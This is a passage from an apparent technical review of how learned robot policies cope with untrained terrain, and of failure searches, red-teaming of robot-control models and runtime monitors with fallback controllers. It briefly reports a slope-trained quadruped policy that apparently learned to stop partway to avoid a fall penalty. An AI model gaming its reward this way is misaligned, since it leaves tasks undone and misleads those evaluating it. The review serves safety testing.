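Three years later, Choi, Ji and colleagues (2023) argued nearly the opposite in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion on Deformable Terrain*. They wrote that policies trained by reinforcement learning do poorly in environments they were not trained in, which keeps them from moving fast on soft ground. They therefore added a model of granular ground to their simulator. The model treats the grains packed under a sinking foot as a growing cone that resists further sinking. A quadruped trained with this model ran across beach sand at about 3 meters per second.

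The two projects set different requirements for their robots. ANYmal averaged 0.45 meters per second on moss, 0.34 in mud and 0.25 in vegetation, where it also used nearly three times as much energy per meter as on moss. Its commands contained only a direction, because Lee and colleagues thought it was unclear what speed was feasible on difficult ground. The robot could therefore slow down, and in training any terrain it could cross faster than 0.2 meters per second counted as passable. Perhaps a policy trained on rigid ground can stay upright on soft ground as long as its task is undemanding.

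Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the speed explanation directly in *GM-Loco*. They trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid on either rigid ground or simulated granular ground, and commanded five speeds from 0.5 to 2.5 meters per second. As the explanation predicts, the rigid-trained policy followed commands on the dry sand of a volleyball court about as well as the others up to 1.0 meters per second, but did much worse at 1.5 and failed at anything faster. The sand-trained policies managed all five speeds.

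On crushed basalt, however, the rigid-trained policy fell at every speed. Kamohara and colleagues blame the combination of slipping grains and an uneven surface. In their detailed simulation of grains, the same kind of policy had succeeded in 98 percent of runs on basalt and in none on sand. Those runs started at 1.0 meters per second, so the sand result doesn't contradict the slow walks on the volleyball court, but the basalt result was badly wrong. The simulated basalt had the right stiffness but presumably lacked the bumps of the real pile.

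Their rigid-trained policy also lacked the terrain encoder that their final method uses to interpret recent movements, so it is a weaker baseline than Lee and colleagues' policy. They don't say how many times they ran each condition.

A second comparison suggests that soft-ground training can help at low speed too. In *MILD*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the cone model to a two-legged robot's large feet by dividing each foot into 154 pieces that sink separately. They compared their policy on the real robot with two methods that train on varied but rigid terrain. The table gives the cost of transport, which is the power used divided by the product of weight and speed.

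| Commanded speed (m/s) | Soft-ground model | Rigid, with memory | Rigid, with a gait clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1.42 |

The policies trained on rigid ground walked at all four speeds but used roughly 30 to 70 percent more energy. The difference was already present at 0.3 meters per second and did not grow steadily with speed. Luo and colleagues don't specify the surface for this comparison, and the three controllers differ in more than their ground model, so the extra energy use may have other causes.

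Speed explains part of the disagreement. More generally, a policy has some spare strength, balance and time to work with, and unmodeled ground uses up some of it. There is less to spare at high speed, on two legs, or on a surface that is both loose and bumpy. Choi and colleagues claim that policies can't perform well in environments they haven't experienced. They are right about performance near the machine's limits, but the claim is too strong in general, since ANYmal did walk through the snow.

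### Trials that count the falls

Some recent papers report failures in enough detail to measure how far robustness to trained conditions extends to untrained ones. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 10 trials per policy on a Unitree Go2 quadruped, alternating between policies so that a drying floor or a draining battery would affect them equally.

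On a wet vinyl sheet, a policy trained at a fixed friction of 1.0 fell in 3 of 10 trials, while one trained with friction from 0.6 to 1.0 never fell. If the policies were equally good, the first would still have all three falls by chance about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence for the reasonable idea that varying friction during training helps.

In Naik and colleagues' second test, the robot had to walk across the side of a slope in an indoor copy of the lunar surface. A policy trained without any randomization fell in 9 of 10 trials, usually within a couple of seconds. The policy trained with varied friction, masses and limb lengths had never trained on a slope either, but it crossed in some trials and fell in others. A slope shifts the robot's weight to one side and makes its feet more likely to slip, so this training was probably relevant. A policy that had trained on slopes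 either crossed or stopped partway. The researchers suspect it had learned to avoid the penalty for falling by stopping.

On a flat part of the same facility, all three policies did about equally well. Testing only there would have made randomization look useless.

In *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling*, Kadokawa, Matsunaga and colleagues (2026) studied ground that gives way. Their robot, a quadruped with wheels on its feet, had to back out onto firm ground after a wheel lost support. They built four kinds of collapse: a thin sponge over a gap, a rubber sheet that sagged slowly, sliding wooden blocks, and an avalanche of plastic balls. They tested each method in 25 real trials per kind of collapse, spread over five separately trained policies.

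Policies trained only on solid ground almost never succeeded on the sponge or the rubber sheet, and succeeded on the blocks and balls in about half the trials or fewer, even with a detector that triggered a retreat when it sensed a collapse. The same setup also failed in over 80 percent of simulated trials, apparently because the policy could not keep the robot balanced long enough to complete the retreat. Policies trained on simulated collapses succeeded on average in more than four of five trials for every type of collapse except the sliding blocks. Their simulator modeled collapses only through changes in contact forces, as ground that weakened, sank or slipped, and included no sponge or plastic balls.

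A further experiment in simulation shows the limits of the spillover. Kadokawa and colleagues simulated three types of collapse, in which the ground vanishes soon after contact, sinks first, or slips sideways. Policies trained on all three succeeded about 90 percent of the time on each. When the researchers left one type out of training, success on that type fell to about 40 percent or less, and to below 10 percent for ground that vanishes soon after contact, even though all three types end with a wheel in the air. Policies trained on collapses only while driving forward succeeded in over 85 percent of forward trials but in less than 20 percent of backward ones.

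### Why robustness spills over

The simplest explanation for unexpected robustness is feedback. Suppose thick grass tips the quadruped 2 degrees to the left with every step, and the policy corrects half of its tilt before the next one. The tilt after each push settles at the value $x$ for which

$$x=\tfrac12x+2$$

or 4 degrees. Without corrections it would reach 40 degrees after 20 steps. The policy needs no model of grass for this, only a sensor for tilt. But if the legs can correct at most 3 degrees per step and the grass pushes by 4, the tilt grows until the robot falls. Feedback therefore absorbs unmodeled effects up to a limit and then fails abruptly, which fits the humanoid's sudden trouble on sand above 1.5 meters per second.

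Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because nearly every policy has it. The policy that fell on 9 of 10 slope crossings received the same sensor readings as the ones that did better.

Memory also lets a policy change strategy. When ANYmal's front foot catches on a step, the policy lifts it higher on the next swing, up to 22.5 centimeters compared with 12.9 in normal walking. The trials with locked finger joints support this role for memory. Memory does not supply the useful response itself, though, and ANYmal's policy learned this reflex, which nobody programmed, by training on steps.

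That points to a third explanation, that many new conditions resemble trained ones. A root that catches a leg produces much the same feedback as the edge of a step, and mud that gives way produces much the same feedback as ground that is lower than expected. Kadokawa and colleagues observed the reverse confusion, in which their policies sometimes reacted to an ordinary downward step as if it were a collapse and retreated. This explanation has the strongest support of the three because it also predicts failures. Their policies did badly on the type of collapse missing from training and when entering a collapse backward, even though feedback was available throughout.

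This is less reassuring for a designer than the videos from the forest. The resemblance between simulated and real conditions is much harder to judge in advance than after a success. Few people would have guessed that training on ground that sinks or slips would do so little to prepare a robot for ground that vanishes.

### What demonstrations leave out

Most studies of this kind run too few trials to establish reliability or rank methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual number of trials for robot manipulation at 10 to 60. According to *Physical AI*, even 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 13.9 percent, and telling a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 trials per policy. At five minutes each, that is about 30 hours of robot time per policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, quotes a warning that many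 robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". It also describes a way to reduce the number of trials needed by grading how far each attempt got. In one case, this established a difference with 18 trials instead of 80.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent, but trials run on one robot in one afternoon share a floor, a battery and an operator, and often a single trained policy. When Cha and colleagues altered their humanoid's hardware, some policies trained with random forces completed the task, while others trained the same way failed or veered badly off course. A team that had trained only one policy could have reported either result. Dai and colleagues' five-trial hardware tests of their adapted biped have the same weakness.

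Statistical analysis can't correct for how the test conditions were chosen. The people who trained the robot hand also chose the giraffe test, and they could see in advance that the hand would probably cope with it. Many "unseen" conditions are also less new than they sound. Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, tested a real quadruped with a locked knee, on stilts and under heavy loads, but their training had varied motor strength, body shape and mass. Repeated field tests also make conditions less new. If a team watches its robot fall in the snow, adjusts the training and returns to the same hill, snow has influenced the policy without ever being simulated.

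Failures can also go unreported. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) says that papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions, what counted as success, or how the robot failed. A video of a robot crossing a stream proves that it can, but doesn't show how many earlier attempts failed.

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) gives more detail. It covers 79 runs over four days and plots, for each day, the share of runs still upright after a given distance. The plots use Kaplan–Meier estimates, a method from medical survival studies that can include runs that ended without a fall, such as two in which the robot stopped and stayed balanced. The same project trained a policy without randomization. In simulation, this policy survived about as often as the randomized one, but when it controlled the real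 bicycle, strong vibrations made the bicycle fall immediately.

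## Searching simulators for failures nobody anticipated

A simulator can run far more trials than any team could on hardware, but random trials can easily miss a rare failure. Researchers therefore also write programs that search for conditions under which a policy fails.

### Why random tests miss rare failures

Suppose a policy fails once per million runs on average. The chance that $N$ random runs include no failure is $(1-10^{-6})^N$. For 100,000 runs this is about 0.90, so about nine out of ten test campaigns of that size would find no failures. It takes about 3 million runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

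Some learned robots already fail too rarely for random testing to find their failures reliably. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated Unitree Go2 quadruped that failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs on varied terrain. At that rate, a test of 1,000 random runs would show no failure about 70 percent of the time.

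In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The median humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a single fall, more than the humanoid's entire training, which took fewer than 300,000. Random testing was also poor for comparing policies, since 36 of 50 snapshots saved during training never failed in the tests, which left no way to choose among them.

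### From a requirement to a score

Falsification replaces random trials with a directed search for a violation of a stated requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that treat the controller as a black box, so they only need to run the simulator and observe the result.

Imagine a car traveling at 20 meters per second toward a stationary obstacle 50 meters ahead. The tester first writes the requirement as a formula. In signal temporal logic, a notation for quantities that change over time, it could be

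$$\psi=\Box_{[0,10]}\,(d\ge 2)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle in meters and the box means "at every moment from 0 to 10 seconds".

The next step is to score how close a run comes to violating the formula. The usual score, called robustness, is here the smallest distance during the run minus the required 2 meters:

$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le 10}d(t)-2$$

A positive score is the margin by which the car met the requirement, and a negative score means a violation.

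Suppose the search can vary the tires' friction coefficient $\mu$ and the delay $\delta$ before the brakes act. The car covers $20\delta$ meters before braking and $20^2/(2\mu g)$ meters while braking, where $g$ is 9.81 meters per second squared.

| Friction | Delay (s) | Closest distance (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
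| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The first three runs would all get the same pass-or-fail result. The score shows that less friction and a longer delay each reduce the margin, so an optimizer tries them together and finds the violation. A realistic simulator has no simple stopping formula, so the optimizer has to run it for every candidate. CMA-ES, a common optimizer, draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, shifts the distribution toward those with the worst outcomes for the controller, and repeats.

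More complicated requirements can make the score a poor guide. Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The score at each moment is the larger of $d_h-500$ and $d_v-100$, where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. If the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, the score is 2,500, and bringing them to the same altitude doesn't change it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that such scores are generally neither smooth nor convex, so most falsification tools use optimizers that don't need derivatives.

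Sometimes a test gives no useful score, only a record of whether the agent failed. For agents that rarely fail, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends trying the hardest tasks first and, if those reveal no failures, spreading the tests evenly over the possible inputs.

### Searches against learned robot policies

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared directed search with randomization on three large pretrained robot-control models, including Pi 0.5, in ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. The search could change 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the light, and the colors of the table and its reflections. A repair program kept each scene consistent with its instruction, so that a bowl described as "next to the plate" stayed there.

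Each method had 3,200 runs, four per scene. Randomization drew scenes from a fixed distribution close to the default. CMA-ES searched only for scenes with a high failure rate. The researchers' own method, Q-DEG, also favored scenes that produced different activity inside the model, to avoid finding the same weakness repeatedly. The comparison kept only scenes where the model failed in some of the four runs but not all. The table gives each original model's success rate in percent on a held-out share of these scenes.

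| Model | Default scenes | Found by randomization | Found by CMA-ES | Found by Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 97 | 29 | 28 | 55 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96 | 56 | 46 | 47 |
| Pi 0.5 | 98 | 77 | 55 | 38 |

All three models were nearly perfect on the default scenes, but every method found hundreds of scenes that caused trouble. Directed search made the most difference for π0.5, the most robust model. For π0-FAST, small random changes were enough to cause trouble, and Q-DEG's scenes were easier than the random ones.

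Randomization might have done better with a different width. Zhao and colleagues also tried drawing every number uniformly from its full allowed range, but the models then failed so consistently that few scenes met the criterion, and none did for π0-FAST. They didn't report any width in between.

A search can also cover object shape, which most tests fix or take from a catalog. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) moved selected points on an object's surface and used a deformation model to bend the rest smoothly. They then used an optimizer to search for plausible shapes that made a policy fail at grasping, inserting a plug or opening a drawer. The failures carried over to a real arm, where success fell from 90 percent with the original object to as low as 22.5 percent with a shape found in simulation.

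Walking policies have similar weaknesses. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested quadruped controllers that had already been trained, whereas the adversaries discussed earlier acted during training. The team's search found sequences of small disturbances that made state-of-the-art controllers fail, and the team also validated the approach on a real robot.

### Finding a likely failure

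Many failures that a search finds are too improbable to matter. Corso and colleagues therefore distinguish finding any failure from finding the most likely one and from estimating the total probability of failure. The last two tasks require a probability for each disturbance. For the braking car, suppose that friction and delay are independent and normally distributed. Friction has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and delay has a mean of 0.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds.

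| Task | Answer for the braking car |
|---|---|
| Find a failure | Friction 0.6 and delay 0.8 s |
| Find the most likely failure | Friction 0.558 and delay 0.574 s, about 27 times as likely |
| Estimate the failure probability | About 0.6 percent of runs |

Adaptive stress testing addresses the second task with reinforcement learning. A learning program chooses the disturbances, and in the version by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, its reward is

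$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a bonus for causing a failure, $d$ is how far the run was from failure, and $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability density of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. The logarithms add up to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence. With a large enough bonus, the program first learns to cause failures and then searches for more likely ones.

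Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. It found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none when given the same computing time as the search. Where the search found nothing, the researchers couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

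They also looked for encounters that ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS. The search covered 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each. It found 28 such runs, from 10 starting situations. A search of the same size for near collisions that occurred only with TCAS found 39 runs, from 22 starting situations. These results agree with other evidence that ACAS X is safer overall, but they also gave the developers specific cases where TCAS did better, often because it had warned the pilots earlier.

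The method remains in use, for example on ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

### Estimating how often failures happen

A search that concentrates on dangerous conditions produces far more failures than normal operation would. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability density of condition $x$, $q(x)$ is its density in the test, and $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ runs is

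$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

A failure under conditions that the test made 100 times as common counts as one hundredth of a failure.

It is hard to know which conditions to make more common before seeing any failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the failure probability $f(x)$ from the starting condition $x$, using data from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. To find one failure, they drew many starting conditions, which takes little compute, and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent survived, they repeated this with a new set. With this method, finding a fall by the median humanoid took an expected 33 episodes instead of 110,000.

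To estimate the failure rate, they sampled conditions in proportion to $\sqrt{f(x)}\,p(x)$, which gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are exact. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 percent reliability took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 with random sampling. They had measured the true rate with 20 million random episodes, so the comparison is a good check of the method.

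The method works only if the early agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. If a new kind of failure occurs where the predicted risk is low, a short test will probably miss it and underestimate the failure rate. A longer test might include a single such failure with an enormous weight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights by drawing some test runs from the ordinary distribution. If 10 percent of the runs are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10.

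Finding the single most likely failure can leave other kinds undiscovered, so some researchers train models to generate varied failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into samples, and trains it in repeated rounds until its output resembles the distribution of failures. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate failures of a self-driving car at a four-way intersection. The method needed no external dataset and no knowledge of how the driving system worked.

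### In what sense the failures are unanticipated

These searches are best at finding combinations of known factors that nobody thought to test. Lee and colleagues rarely found a near collision with a single cause. In one example, two aircraft were turning toward each other and crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction. The lower aircraft then began to climb into the other's path. The simulator included turns, altitude changes and response delays, but no tester had to think to combine them this way.

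A failure that surprises testers can already be known to others. In some three-aircraft encounters, conflicting messages led the collision avoidance system ACAS X to instruct all three pilots to climb at the same rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The system's developers already knew about the problem when the researchers reported it.

A search cannot find failures caused by factors the simulator lacks. In *DR2L*, Niu, Hu and colleagues (2021) tried to find "corner cases" for a self-driving car on a five-lane highway with eight other cars. Their program varied only the cars' initial speeds, from 0 to 30 meters per second, and the other cars never changed speed or lane. It could find a dangerous combination of initial speeds, but not a failure caused by another car braking suddenly. For the quadruped, a search might find that a heavy load and a slippery floor cause a fall only during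 a sharp turn, but it could not find a fall caused by a cracked leg, which the simulator does not model.

Missing factors also distort estimates of how likely the discovered failures are. Some of the near collisions involved a pilot suddenly flying toward another aircraft. The simulator omitted the earlier alert that real pilots receive about nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues judged these cases even rarer than their model predicted. A missing factor could also make a failure more common than predicted.

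The written requirement limits the search as well, since a search for falls would overlook a gait like the biped's knee-walking.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

An optimizer that searches for low scores may exploit a weakness in the simulator instead of the policy. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a small self-driving car in simulation and in reality. Adversarial changes to camera images caused failures much more easily in simulation, and those failures did not correlate with real ones.

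Other simulated failures also occur on real hardware. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) recreated simulated scenarios on a test track with a full-size car. Two of the scenarios had produced failures in simulation, and five of their eight track runs were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the test pedestrian. Another scenario had been safe in simulation, with a minimum distance of 5.85 meters, but in one track run the car came within 1.94 meters of the pedestrian. A falsification study that replays only simulated failures on hardware would miss cases like this, where the simulator overstates the safety margin.

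*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) filters out false failures by running each failing test in three simulators and treating it as valid only if the system fails in all of them. This should remove many simulator artifacts, but it can also discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces. It also cannot reveal failures caused by factors that all three simulators omit.

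Well-chosen real tests can provide information that simulators lack. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) combines extensive simulation with a statistical model fitted to a few hardware runs. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses results from a stand-in that is easier to test to choose tests on the target system, and it found a manipulation task where only the target failed. For a quadruped, it started with 10 scenarios and selected 20 more. The failures occurred at high commanded speeds, when the robot came near the boxes marking the edge of the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. They therefore resulted from how the obstacle avoidance software interacted with the test area, not from a weakness in how the robot walked.

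### Learned world models as simulators

A generative world model learns from recordings to predict what happens next, often as video. It could widen the search because nobody has to program each effect. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) edits images of real scenes to add new objects or change the background, then uses Google's video model Veo to generate the results of the robot's actions. The system correctly predicted which policies would do better and which kinds of change would hurt them most, and it also exposed unsafe behavior.

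In this approach the tester still decides which objects to add, and the video model must predict their effects correctly. A picture of an oily floor is useful only if the model has learned how feet slip on oil. But like motor models learned from hardware, world models can pick up effects in their training recordings that nobody has identified.

But recordings often contain few failures. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) reports that developers add failure data to keep such models from always predicting success.

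*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found an extreme case of this bias. It rebuilt learned simulators of the four-legged ANYmal D from 10,000 rows of recorded data, none of which was a fall. The simulators were accurate on held-out recordings. Policies trained in them fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes in the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. Training had led the policies into states and commands about seven times as far from the recorded data as those of a successful policy, where the learned simulators' errors favored the policies. A search for failures in such a simulator would find almost none.

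*StressDream* (2026) tries to correct the bias by steering video models toward failures that the tester describes in words. Steered videos showed failures that ordinary generation often missed. This makes the search more pessimistic, but the tester has to name the failure in advance. Steering a model too strongly could also produce accidents that the robot's actions would not cause in reality.

### Retraining on the failures a search finds

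Retraining can fix many of the failures a search finds, although it sometimes damages behavior that worked before. Goel and colleagues retrained policies on individual object shapes that had caused them to fail. In simulation, success on those shapes rose by up to 60 percentage points, with no loss of performance on the original object. On the real arm, success with a difficult shape recovered to as much as 90 percent. Each retraining targets one known shape, however, and another search may find a different shape that causes failure.

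To test whether the benefit generalizes, Zhao and colleagues retrained each model on its own successful runs in the scenes each method found. The table shows Pi 0.5's success rates, in percent, on the default tasks and on held-out scenes.

| Retrained on scenes from | Default | Randomization scenes | CMA-ES scenes | Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98 | 77 | 55 | 38 |
| Randomization | 86 | 78 | 49 | 62 |
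| CMA-ES | 94 | 83 | 69 | 70 |
| Q-DEG | 96 | 88 | 58 | 82 |

Training on Q-DEG's varied scenes helped even with scenes that other methods had found. Training on random scenes mostly did not help with new random scenes, and it lowered performance on the default tasks by 13 points. The results were worse for π0-FAST. Retraining it on CMA-ES scenes reduced its success on other CMA-ES scenes from 28 to 25 percent and on Q-DEG scenes from 55 to 37 percent. All the held-out scenes varied the same 25 numbers. They also came from searches against the original models, so a new search against a retrained model would be a harder test.

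He and colleagues tried to limit the damage by keeping the original policy and training a second one, with extra training on conditions that a learned predictor rated as risky. The predictor also determined which policy controlled the robot. For the Go2 quadruped, six rounds of this training lowered failures from 3.58 to 2.43 per 10,000 runs, and adjusting the risk threshold for switching policies lowered them further, to 1.47. Extra training on randomly chosen terrain lowered failures only to 3.57 at best, but the two training procedures also differed in other settings.

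On two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, the specialist alone failed more often than the original policy. Combining the two policies worked better than using either alone, but it also introduced new failures. In 1,000 episodes of one set, the combination succeeded in 19 where the original policy had failed and failed in 8 where the original had succeeded.

A real arm picking up a banana failed in an estimated 11.2 percent of cases with the original policy and 3.7 percent with the combination. The importance weights were unequal, which made the 50 trials only about as informative as 12 ordinary ones, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

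## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and handing over control

No search before deployment covers everything a robot will meet, so engineers also add safeguards that work during operation. A runtime monitor checks whether conditions still seem manageable for the learned policy. If they don't, a simpler fallback controller takes over. The policy then doesn't have to handle every unmodeled factor, but when it can't handle one, the monitor has to react in time and the fallback has to work despite it.

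### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for handing over control is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (Crenshaw, 2008). *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast program that nobody has managed to verify sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct despite any errors in the fast program.

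It is often impossible to tell whether a robot's next command is correct. Sha's solution is to check where the command would leave the system. At each time step:

1. The learned policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the robot safe from that state, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

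The fallback's recoverable set is the set of states from which it can keep the robot safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as a set of safe states that the robot never leaves once the fallback is in control. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a second controller that uses control laws developed for the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the region where the second controller can keep it stable.

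A standing quadruped shows why the switch has to happen early. Treat the robot as a weight 0.3 meters above the ground, with its left and right feet 0.2 meters apart. Let $x$ be the weight's sideways distance from the midpoint between the feet and $v$ its sideways speed. In a standard simplified model of balance, the robot can recover without taking a step only if

$$\left|x+\frac{v}{\omega}\right|<0.1\ \text{m},\qquad \omega=\sqrt{\frac{g}{0.3\ \text{m}}}\approx5.7\ \text{per second}$$

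If the weight is only 2 centimeters off center but moving outward at 0.5 meters per second, $x+v/\omega$ is 10.7 centimeters and the robot can no longer save itself this way, although it still looks upright. Inside the recoverable set, $x+v/\omega$ can change by at most 1.14 meters per second. If detection and handover take 40 milliseconds, it can grow by up to 4.6 centimeters before the handover is complete, so the monitor has to switch at 5.4 centimeters. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this common way of setting the margin from the fastest possible change and the length of a time step.

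A cautious estimate of the recoverable set makes the monitor interrupt the policy more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) reduces these interruptions for mobile robots by recalculating the set for the current context and choosing among several fallback controllers. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback.

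Simplex was designed for an untrusted controller in a well-understood physical system, but an unmodeled factor changes the physics. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) warns that physical failures can change a system's dynamics so much that the design stops working. On an oily floor, the quadruped's feet slide when it tries to push back, so the true recoverable set is smaller than the calculated one and the monitor switches too late. A monitor for unfamiliar conditions therefore also has to look for signs that the model no longer applies.

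### What monitors measure

Unusual inputs are one such sign. Let $e$ be a list of sensor readings, or of a network's internal activations, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in normal operation. The Mahalanobis distance

$$d(e)=\sqrt{(e-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu)}$$

measures how far $e$ is from the mean in units of normal variation. Another common signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to differ elsewhere.

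If $\hat f$ is a model of the undamaged robot on ordinary ground, its error in predicting the next state, $\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat f(s_t,a_t)\rVert$, reveals changes in physics even when everything looks normal. An oily floor might look dry to the camera, but a foot on it slides farther than $\hat f$ predicts. The residual observer that Yang and colleagues built for their heavily loaded quadruped works on a similar principle. The drawback is that the error appears only after the foot slips.

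Other monitors look for signs that the task is failing. Much recent work concerns vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models often plan several steps ahead, and successive plans overlap. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm when the overlapping parts disagree or when the network's internal activations are unusual, and it needs no examples of failure. But a stalled robot may still produce consistent plans, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor called Sentinel that treats erratic behavior and lack of progress as separate problems. According to *VLA-Scope* (2026), Sentinel uses a vision-language model to judge progress.

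*SAFE* (2025) argues that treating everything unfamiliar as a failure is too strict for a general-purpose robot, which constantly gets new tasks and succeeds at many of them. *SAFE* trains a small network on a robot model's internal activations from both successful and failed runs. The table shows how well several signals separated failures from successes across four simulated combinations of model and benchmark. Each value is the percentage chance that a failed run gets a higher alarm score than a successful one, so guessing would give 50.

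| Signal | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Activations closer to failed than to successful runs (Mahalanobis) | 80 | 67 |
| The same comparison with learned novelty detectors | 75 | 66 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 71 | 71 |
| Network trained by *SAFE* | 81 | 78 |

The methods that compare activations lost 9 to 13 points on new tasks, while the one that measures variation among sampled actions lost almost nothing. But sampling ten actions at every step slows a large model down, which can make this method impractical on a real robot.

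These scores don't measure whether the alarm came in time. In *SAFE*'s examples from a real arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, counted only alarms that came at or before the failure. They trained their monitor on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it would learn the warning signs instead of the aftermath.

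The next table shows the percentage of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. A monitor that stopped randomly chosen runs at the start would score 20.

| Monitor | Simulation, familiar skills | Simulation, new skill | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podolinsky and colleagues | 68 | 39 | 48 | 26 |
| *SAFE* (version with memory) | 63 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
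| Mahalanobis comparison | 71 | 16 | 43 | 20 |

The Mahalanobis comparison was the best of the three on familiar simulated skills, but no better than chance on new ones. On new real-world tasks, the best score was only 6 points above chance. A monitor trained on past failures has trouble generalizing, much as the policy does.

### Conformal calibration and its assumption

Somebody has to choose the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. Conformal calibration is a way to make this choice from examples. The engineer records $n$ successful runs and notes the highest score in each. For a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$th smallest of these scores, where

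$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

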